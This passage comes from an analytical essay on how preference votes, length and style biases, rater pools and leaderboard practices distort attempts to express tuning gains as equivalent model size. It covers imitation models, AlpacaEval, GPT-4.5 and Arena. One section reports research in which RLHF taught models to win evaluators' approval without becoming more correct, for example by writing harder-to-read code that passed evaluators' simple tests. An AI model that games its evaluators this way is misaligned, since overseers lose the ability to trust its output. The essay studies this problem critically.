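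The raters' scores did, however, reflect model size. They levelled off as the amount of imitation data grew but kept rising with the size of the base model, as did the benchmark scores. (The smallest model belonged to an older family, so size was not the only difference.) A curve fitted to these votes would therefore rise with model size. The conversion goes wrong because imitation also produces a large gain in preference from style, and the formula converts that gain into parameters as if it came from knowledge.

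A small model can still sometimes gain ability from a larger one's answers. The narrow training set raised scores on Natural Questions. In the reasoning experiment by Boizard and colleagues, worked solutions from a large model helped small ones much more than plain answers did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need far more data, and that a better base model was the more promising approach.

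### Approval without correctness

RLHF could have a similar effect without any model to copy, by rewarding answers that merely look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the second, a model of the same size wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it.

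On the reading task, RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators accepted by 9.4 percentage points with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and by 6.0 points with one trained for the task. On programming, the increase was 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. Among problems that the programming model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted 29.6% of the programs before and 47.9% after. This training would have a multiple above one on a curve of acceptance against model size, but about one on a curve of correctness.

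Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found faults in the training code that considerably weaken the reading result. The code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in more than 85% of cases, and the reward model was never given the passage. The model therefore had almost no way to earn reward except by sounding right. When they gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and used a newer base model that reasoned step by step, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

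Wen and colleagues reran only the version with the Arena-based reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. They defend the missing information as realistic because human evaluators also work with limited information. This is true of some rating jobs, but a developer would normally let the model read the passage.

The programming experiment is better evidence because its fault was milder. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests and were harder to read, so evaluators relied on those tests even more. Approval can therefore rise without an increase in correctness when training rewards only what a hurried judge checks. It is still unclear how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

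### One model, told to be brief or verbose

AlpacaEval is a widely used test that replaces human raters with a cheaper and faster language model. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

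These win rates are 313 Elo points apart. At 80 points per tenfold increase in parameters, one sentence in the prompt was equivalent to making the model 8,200 times larger.

Dubois and colleagues corrected for length with a regression, as OpenAI's summarisation study had done. Theirs has three terms:

log-odds of a win = model + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + instruction

Here ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the result for that model. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After the regression is fitted, the length term is set to zero, as if both answers were equally long.

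| Model | Win rate, brief to verbose | Change in points | Length-controlled win rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 313 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 68 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 201 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 116 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% to 23.2% | 186 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 107 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 125 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 2 |

The correction almost eliminates the effect for Mixtral but leaves more than half of it for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4. At a slope of 80, the 107 points that remain for the older GPT-4 correspond to a factor of 22 in model size. Some of the remaining effect may be a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful, but a regression on length can't separate useful detail from padding.

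Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human voters from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The models that fell furthest were openly available ones trained with RLHF, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that their developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. A developer might want to claim a multiple of size for models like these.

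The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method of training on preference votes without a separate reward model, known as DPO, and compared it with standard RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts. Human raters, GPT-4 with a prompt that asked for the better and more concise summary, and GPT-4 with a prompt that didn't mention concision all judged the same comparison:

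| Judge | Win rate of DPO over standard RLHF | M if b = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 58% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4, asked about concision | 54% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 0.55 |

With 272 human responses, the 58% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. The third row is harder to explain by chance. Yet GPT-4 with the simple prompt agreed with individual human votes 70% of the time, more often than humans agreed with each other (65%). Such agreement, which developers often cite to justify using a model as the judge, is not enough to support a size multiple. A judge can agree with most votes and still err mostly in one direction, as this one did towards longer summaries.

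Model judges may also favour their own answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and model judgments in several languages. GPT-4's average rank was 1.4 places higher when a GPT model was the judge, the largest rise of any of the 11 models.

### Experts and everyone else

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in answers to 40 general questions, so that they knew which answers were worse. They had GPT-4 write each answer in twelve versions, correct or flawed, and about 50 or 100 words long. Crowdworkers, people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two language models then compared the versions. Three of the twelve are enough to show the disagreement:

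| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, while experts rated them 137 points below. If we assume a slope of 80 points per tenfold increase in parameters for both groups, fine-tuning that changed a model's answers from the short correct kind to the long mistaken kind would be equivalent to multiplying its parameters by 4.9 when crowdworkers judge, and to dividing them by about 50 when experts judge.

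But the two groups' size curves would probably not have the same slope. The experts' ratings of the twelve versions span 330 points, while the crowdworkers' span only 170. If the experts' size curve were steeper in the same proportion, their multiple would be about an eighth instead of a fiftieth. The experts also judged only 200 comparisons, so their gap of 137 points has a standard error of roughly 90. The direction of the disagreement is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

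GPT-4's ratings span 900 points because it was far more decisive than either group of people. This makes it risky to combine one judge's rating gap with another's size curve. For crowdworkers, the gap between the long and short correct answers was 121 points, which gives an M of 33 if their slope is 80. Combining GPT-4's gap of 386 points with the crowdworkers' slope would give an M of 67,000.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a larger study of fiction, gives a firmer example. AI models and trained writers imitated the style of 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. In one condition, the models worked from instructions and examples. In the other, ChatGPT had also been fine-tuned on one author's complete works. The judges were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated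 general readers.

The published odds ratios divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so the odds of an AI win are their square root. For writing quality, this gives:

| Judges | AI win rate, prompted | AI win rate, fine-tuned | Gain in points | M if b = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 26.5% | 58% | 233 | 820 |
| General readers | 57.4% | 70% | 95 | 15 |

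The trained writers' multiple is more than fifty times the general readers'. The difference between the two gains is over three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise. The prompted passages came from three models and the fine-tuned ones from ChatGPT alone, which affects both groups' figures. The two multiples would be equal only if the trained writers' size curve were about 2.5 times as steep as the general readers', and nobody has measured either curve.

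In Wu and Aji's study, the long mistaken answers impressed the crowdworkers more than the experts, but here the experts saw the larger improvement, so an analyst can't assume that using expert judges always lowers the multiple. Fine-tuning removed the clichés that the trained writers disliked in the prompted passages. General readers had not objected to the clichés, so they had less to gain from their removal.

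The judges' written reasons fit this explanation. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found that lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) likewise found two main types of reader in judgments of AI stories. One type, largely lay readers, prioritised rich language and ease of reading.

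### Countries, age groups and topics

OpenAI's second group of contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first, but both groups came from the same two suppliers. Studies that recruit more widely find larger differences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models, and asked participants to include controversial or personally important topics. Relative to the overall ranking, LLaMA 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa.

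Some of this movement is noise, since the top ten models often changed order when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants. The difference between PRISM's ranking and Chatbot Arena's is better established. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than on Arena, and small open models such as Zephyr 7B ranked significantly higher. Zephyr did well on controversial topics but not in ordinary conversation, and participants gave refusals lower scores. A developer who measured Zephyr's equivalent size on PRISM's controversial prompts might therefore be measuring its willingness to discuss topics such as abortion. Kirk and colleagues had also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which limited the advantage of long answers.

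Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, ran a much larger study, with 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain and 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. Ranks also exaggerate differences where models are close together, as many in the lower half were. But the order at the top was fairly clear, with one model 95.6% likely to be the best, and a drop from second to tenth is still large.

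The quality being judged also limits how large a gap can be. Participants in that study called a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. If a tie counts as half a win, a model that won every decisive comparison on trust, ethics and safety would have a win rate of 67.5%, or a lead of 127 points. If it did the same in the overall comparisons, it would lead by more than 500. A curve of trust against model size measured this way would be shallow even if larger models were much more trustworthy, because casual conversations seldom test trustworthiness.

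These studies may still understate how much people disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did, and raters with opposite tastes have little to disagree about when two answers are nearly alike. Even so, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found substantial differences between groups of voters in Chatbot Arena's data. A multiple measured with one pool of raters therefore applies only to that pool, and a developer who plans to serve other people would need to measure both D and b again.

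### When style is what the user wants

Votes won by style still reflect something useful, because a clear, well-organised answer saves readers time. Gudibande and colleagues accepted this. Their imitation models followed instructions much better than the base models and also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution, so they produced text that was less toxic. The researchers considered imitation a useful way for a developer with a strong base model to avoid paying for new training data.

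For some purposes, the vote is also the best measure available. Fiction can't be scored against correct answers, and a publisher who sells to general readers has good reason to care that they chose the fine-tuned model 70% of the time, whatever the trained writers thought.

The defence is weaker when an answer's value depends on something raters didn't check. One of Wu and Aji's mistaken answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. A reader who follows that advice gets no benefit from the extra fifty words that helped such answers win votes. Preferences are a good guide to usefulness when raters can see everything that will matter to the user, as they mostly can with tone and layout. With facts, code and medical advice, the user may discover a fault only later.

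Even a vote that measures usefulness well does not give a model's equivalent size. A company that wants a polite assistant to rewrite emails might reasonably choose the 13-billion-parameter imitation model over a far larger untuned one. But the company would be wrong to conclude from the model's ratings that it could answer customers' factual questions as well as a 175-billion-parameter model. The imitation model scored 15 on Natural Questions, five points lower than before the imitation training.

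## GPT-4.5: how much preference more pretraining bought

The studies of imitation and human feedback started with a gain in votes and looked for the increase in scale that would match it. With GPT-4.5, the calculation can start with the increase in scale. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as its largest yet, with far more pretraining (the initial training on text, before any tuning) than earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), testers preferred it to GPT-4o, an earlier and much cheaper model, on 57.0% of everyday queries, 63.2% of professional queries and 56.8% of creative queries.

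If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4o's training compute and nothing else differed, each rating gap is the slope b, the number of points that ten times the compute adds. The last column shows what a 100-point tuning gain would be worth at each slope.

| Queries | Win rate over GPT-4o | Points per tenfold compute | Compute equivalent of a 100-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 57.0% | 49 | 110 times |
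| Professional | 63.2% | 94 | 12 times |
| Creative | 56.8% | 48 | 130 times |

The same 100 points correspond to 110 times the compute on everyday queries and 12 times on professional ones, about a ninefold difference. If OpenAI increased the training text in proportion to the parameters, that would mean about 10 times the parameters for everyday queries and 3.4 times for professional ones.

### Ten times what?

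The factor of ten comes mostly from remarks by people in or close to OpenAI. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left by then, as writing that the model "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". *GPT 4.5* (Lockwood) quotes a discussion among the OpenAI staff who trained the model. One of them described "aiming for another 10x jump", and another said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase. By that rule, the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be a tenfold increase.

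In Kantrowitz's (2025) interview, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Chen also spoke of the "next order of magnitude". But when he explained the model's name, he counted efficiency improvements as well as compute. If the factor of ten includes better algorithms, raw compute increased less than tenfold.

OpenAI (2025) gives another "10x" in the system card, the safety report published with the model. It describes GPT-4.5 as improving on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times. Read literally, that means getting more from each unit of compute, which is different from using ten times as much compute. According to Zvi's *On GPT-4.5*, OpenAI later removed the sentence.

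The remarks that name a baseline all refer to GPT-4, but the testers compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o. By these estimates, if GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, it used about 5.5 times as much as GPT-4o.

The same list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, only 1.7 times GPT-4o's figure. Epoch AI inferred both numbers from the models' benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute was known. A more basic problem is that compute inferred from test scores is already a kind of compute-equivalent figure, so a slope based on it would show how votes rise with test scores, not with the compute OpenAI actually used.

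Hardware gives a more independent estimate. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. For GPT-4o, the range is 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵. Treating these ranges as independent gives a ratio of about 12, with an 80% range of roughly 4.5 to 31. Ten is therefore a reasonable guess, but the uncertainty matters a good deal:

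| Compute ratio | Value of 100 points, everyday | Value of 100 points, professional |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (from benchmark scores) | 3.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.5 (ten times GPT-4) | 33 times | 6.1 times |
| 10 | 110 times | 12 times |
| 31 (top of the hardware range) | 1,100 times | 39 times |

Using the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 as the unit removes the need to know the compute ratio between them. A gain of 100 points equals about two such steps on everyday queries and about one on professional queries.

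### Easy questions

Ten times the compute may have added so much less on everyday queries because testers often saw no real difference between the answers. Zvi wondered how the results would look with an "about the same" button, or without the questions that GPT-4o already answered about as well as possible. Suppose testers saw no real difference on 47% of everyday queries and picked at random, and preferred GPT-4.5 on 63.2% of the rest, the same rate as on professional queries. The everyday win rate would then be 57.0%, the figure OpenAI reported.

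If this is what happened, the table's two multiples need not conflict. The same random votes would dilute the gain from a tuning method that helped only on harder queries. A 100-point gain on professional queries would shrink to 52 points on everyday ones, which at the everyday slope of 49 converts to a multiple of about 12, the same as on professional queries. The multiple would be wrong only if an analyst divided the professional gain by the everyday slope.

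But a method that improved style could win votes even on questions that both models answer correctly, so it could gain its full 100 points on everyday queries. It would then count as equivalent to 110 times the compute, mainly because extra compute has little effect on easy questions.

When a developer pools the votes, the compute multiple also depends on the mix of queries. If a fifth of the queries were professional and the rest everyday, GPT-4.5 would win 58.2% of comparisons, and a 100-point tuning gain would be equivalent to 54 times the compute. If four fifths were professional, the same gain would be equivalent to 15 times the compute. The two multiples differ by more than a factor of three, and few developers say how their test prompts divide between easy and hard requests.

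Benchmarks show what GPT-4.5's scale may have added more clearly than win rates do. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%. On a test of facts about people, the scores were 78% and 28%. Judged by win rate alone, a tuning method that won 57% of everyday comparisons would count as worth ten times the pretraining compute, even if it taught the model no facts.

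### Tuning, testers and chance

GPT-4.5 was also tuned differently from GPT-4o, so the rating gap doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but for GPT-4.5 OpenAI added new techniques that used data derived from smaller models. OpenAI said these improved the model's grasp of nuance and made its conversation more natural, and testers would probably notice both. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has failed a test. GPT-4.5 offers a few words of sympathy and asks whether the user would like to talk or be distracted, while the reply shown for contrast lists six tips.

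If 20 of the 49 everyday points came from the new tuning, pretraining added only 29, and a 100-point gain would correspond to 2,800 times the compute instead of 110 times. But OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o since its release in May 2024, and if GPT-4o's tuning was more polished than GPT-4.5's, the votes understate the benefit of pretraining. The staff discussion that Lockwood quotes also raises the possibility that OpenAI was starting to run short of data for some purposes, in which case ten times the compute might have added more with plentiful new text.

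Sampling error is hard to judge because OpenAI's announcement gives no sample sizes, error bars or rule for ties. With 1,000 comparisons in each category, the everyday gap would have a standard error of 11 points. With that sample size and a compute ratio of exactly ten, the 95% range for a 100-point gain would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 26 to 4,700 on everyday queries and 7 to 25 on professional ones. The difference between the two gaps would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if each category had at least about 480 comparisons.

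At win rates like these, even rounding changes the multiples considerably. On launch day, Chen told Kantrowitz that the preference for GPT-4.5 was 60% for everyday use and "almost like a 70%" for productivity and knowledge work. Taken at face value, those figures would reduce the two multiples from 110 to 26 and from 12 to 4.8.

OpenAI chose the testers and the queries, and published the results to promote a new product. But in a public poll by Karpathy, reported by Willison, voters compared pairs of answers to five prompts and preferred the older model's answer on four. (Willison identifies the older model as GPT-4o, while Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* identifies it as GPT-4.) On the third prompt, only 35% preferred GPT-4.5. A slope calculated from that vote would be minus 108 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would mean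 that no amount of extra pretraining could match a tuning gain.

Five prompts are far too few to estimate a slope, however many people voted. Karpathy also worried that such informal tests had small samples and left too much room for confirmation bias. Still, the poll is a reason to read OpenAI's 56.8% win rate on creative queries cautiously, since the larger model can lead modestly on average and still lose on many prompts.

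A win rate of 57% or 63% may not be a poor result for a tenfold increase in compute. Nathan Labenz, an AI podcaster quoted by Zvi, recalled that GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70% of the time, a gap of 147 points. If that was also a tenfold increase, as the naming convention implies, a 100-point gain from tuning would have been equivalent to 4.8 times the compute then, compared with 12 times on GPT-4.5's professional queries. Each tenfold increase may have added fewer points as the models improved, but the two comparisons used different raters and prompts.

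### What OpenAI did next

Within weeks, an updated GPT-4o ranked level with GPT-4.5 or above it in most categories on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Can the Updated GPT-4o Really Beat GPT-4.5?* If the update changed only the tuning, this gives a compute-equivalent gain without any slope. The better tuning would be equivalent to the whole step from the earlier GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, or about tenfold if that step was tenfold. This figure is rough because ranks are a coarse measure and GPT-4.5's position also reflected its own tuning. The update also shows that a win rate over "GPT-4o" goes out of date quickly, because the name covered several models of different strength.

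GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. Willison lists its launch price as 30 times GPT-4o's for input text and 15 times for output, and OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers. People using it for writing or conversation often thought it worth the money, but OpenAI cared about more than votes on chat. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster".

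GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. Epoch AI says this is because OpenAI focused on post-training, the stage after pretraining, and especially on the methods that produce reasoning models. It estimates a roughly tenfold reduction in pretraining compute, in line with Ho and Berg's estimate for reasoning models.

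In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pretrain, with $2 million spent on better post-training. This tenfold saving is based on benchmark scores, so it can't be compared with the figures of 110 and 12 derived from testers' votes. It also covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

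OpenAI's choice is at most weak evidence that pretraining had become a poor way to improve preference win rates. Competition left OpenAI little time, and the new post-training methods were harder to apply to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Transformer adds that a full hundredfold step beyond GPT-4 would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI could have chosen the smaller model for these reasons even if users would have preferred a larger one.

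Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs and probably exceed GPT-4.5's compute. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the first GPT-6 model, credits "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" together and leads with benchmark scores. Even with a win rate and a compute ratio for such a model, an analyst could not calculate a slope for pretraining alone without knowing how much each of the three contributed.

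## Llama 4 and Gemma 4 on the Arena leaderboard

OpenAI picked the testers and queries behind GPT-4.5's win rates. On Arena, a public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors bring their own prompts and no developer chooses the voters, so developers like to quote its scores when they launch a model. In April 2026, Google cited Arena scores when it said its Gemma 4 models beat others twenty times their size. A year earlier, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had ranked thirty places apart on Arena, even though they had the same number of parameters.

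### How Arena turns votes into scores

Visitors compare two anonymous answers and learn the models' names only after they vote. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, describes the calculation in *Does style matter?* (2024). Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. A logistic regression then finds the model strengths that best predict the winners, which is another way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model. The operators fix one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points and score the rest relative to it, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

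The same regression can adjust for style, much as AlpacaEval's does for length. LMSYS added terms for the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two values, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, while none of the others exceeded 0.031. If the features are scaled in the usual way, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained about 43 points. At 80 points per tenfold increase in parameters, that equals the gain from making the model 3.5 times larger.

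With the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational and can't account for cases where a longer answer is better because it includes the reasoning. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) implies that the adjustment was the default for ordinary chat by August 2025.

Arena voters are self-selected. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls them "model enthusiasts", and their prompts fit that description. In votes from mid-2025, LMArena classed 26% of prompts as coding and 12% as creative writing, whereas writing and brainstorming made up more than half of InstructGPT's prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that one sample of 33,000 Arena conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned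 Chaucer.

The site's design also affects the scores. After a vote, a visitor can ask a follow-up question, and two new models continue from the winning answer. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because the Gemini models did better when they continued from another Gemini model's answer. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests, which brought in longer and harder prompts. Arena found that these votes favoured both the model on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers, so it added regression terms to correct for the two effects.

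### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, in April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported an Arena score of 1417, but for "an experimental chat version" that Meta did not release. That version ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

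Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. With style control, it dropped from second to fifth place, with a score of 1307. The adjustment changes every model's score, so the 110-point drop does not measure the effect of Maverick's style alone. Arena later extended the adjustment to emoji and tone, and the experimental version again lost places. In the same analysis, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a gap of 100 points. At 80 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a very positive tone would be equivalent to 18 times the parameters, though some of that gap may arise because better models also write more cheerfully.

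The two versions of Maverick were the same size, so their difference in rank must come from tuning. Ranks can't be converted into a multiple of model size, but a lead of 100 points, for example, would make the experimental version equivalent to a Maverick with 7 trillion parameters. Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model that Meta was training, had just under 2 trillion.

In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that the model was "customized" for human preference. They said Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to tighten those rules. Interconnects' *Llama 4* called the results "fake", which seems too strong, since the votes were real and Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental version. But a reader who took 1417 as the score of the model Meta released would have been badly misled.

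Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg* that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for leaderboards like Arena had not led to the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's own assistant. He had an obvious interest in playing down a leaderboard on which the released model did poorly. Still, if a team can easily gain that many places without adding parameters, Arena scores are a poor guide to model size.

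Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality users saw to services that were still setting the models up. Setup problems may explain some poor early results on other sites, but not the Arena result, because Meta had said the high-ranking model was a different version.

### Private testing and unequal access to data

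Maverick's experimental version was one of many variants tested on Arena. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million contests and found that Meta had 27 private variants on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Developers could test these variants under false names and publish only the one they liked best.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (Their paper's summary still gives a larger gain, 100 points from 10 variants.) In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants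 arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive.

The two estimates differ mainly because the simulation includes real differences between variants, while Arena's estimate counts only luck. Arena regards finding the best variant as a service to developers and users, which is reasonable for a leaderboard. But finding the best variant doesn't help convert scores into size, because all the variants of a model have the same number of parameters. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059. At 80 points per tenfold increase in size, choosing the first over the second would be equivalent to tripling the model's size.

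They also submitted two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that this was ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals overlapped. Converting the 17-point gap into model size would still make the higher-scoring copy appear 1.6 times larger than the other.

Access to Arena data may matter more than lucky scores. Developers receive the prompts from contests their models take part in, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues estimated that 19.2% of all the data had gone to Google, 20.4% to OpenAI, and 29.7% to 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) combined. To test the data's effect, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the mix. GPT-4o then compared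 each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Rating gap | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

At a slope of 80, the 204-point gain would be equivalent to about 360 times the parameters, yet the model's score on the knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment, so the result doesn't show a gain on the leaderboard itself. Model judges can also be more decisive than people, so a slope of 80 may be too shallow here and the multiple too large. The experiment is better evidence for the contrast between the last two columns than for any particular multiple.

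LMArena disputed other figures too. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the paper of leaving most of them out. The disagreement was mostly about which models to call open. The paper lists open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which had 8.9%, and the two shares add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Many of the researchers who wrote the paper work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after its own model seemed to appear in too few contests.

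Arena has since changed its rules. A model that developers tested anonymously now carries a "preliminary" label until it receives enough votes after its release. If a developer launches a model on Arena before making it public elsewhere, the public version must be identical, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Developers may still test several variants privately.

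### Gemma 4 and "models 20x its size"

Google's *Gemma 4* reported that the two larger Gemma 4 models, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters, were the third and sixth best open models on Arena, and that Gemma 4 "outcompetes models 20x its size" there. The accompanying chart shows scores as of April 1, 2026, the day before Arena added the models to its leaderboard, so the votes presumably came from anonymous testing.

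Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* gives the scores of all ten models on the chart. Six have their size in their names:

| Model | Developer | Billions of parameters | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Google | 26 | 1442 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba | 27 | 1404 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 | 1451 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 120 | 1354 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Alibaba | 122 | 1416 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Alibaba | 397 | 1450 |

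The other four are much larger than Gemma. GLM-5 (1456) and Kimi K2.5 (1455) scored a few points above it, and DeepSeek V3.2 (1425) and Mistral Large 3 (1416) scored below it. DeepSeek's V3 models have 671 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as the larger Gemma, so Google's statement is literally true.

Beating a larger model is also less impressive than it sounds, because size hardly predicts the score across developers. A straight line fitted to the six models in the table falls by about 7 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Without the two Gemma models, the line rises by about 35 points per tenfold increase, but gpt-oss-120b still scores 50 points below the smallest Qwen model, which has less than a quarter as many parameters.

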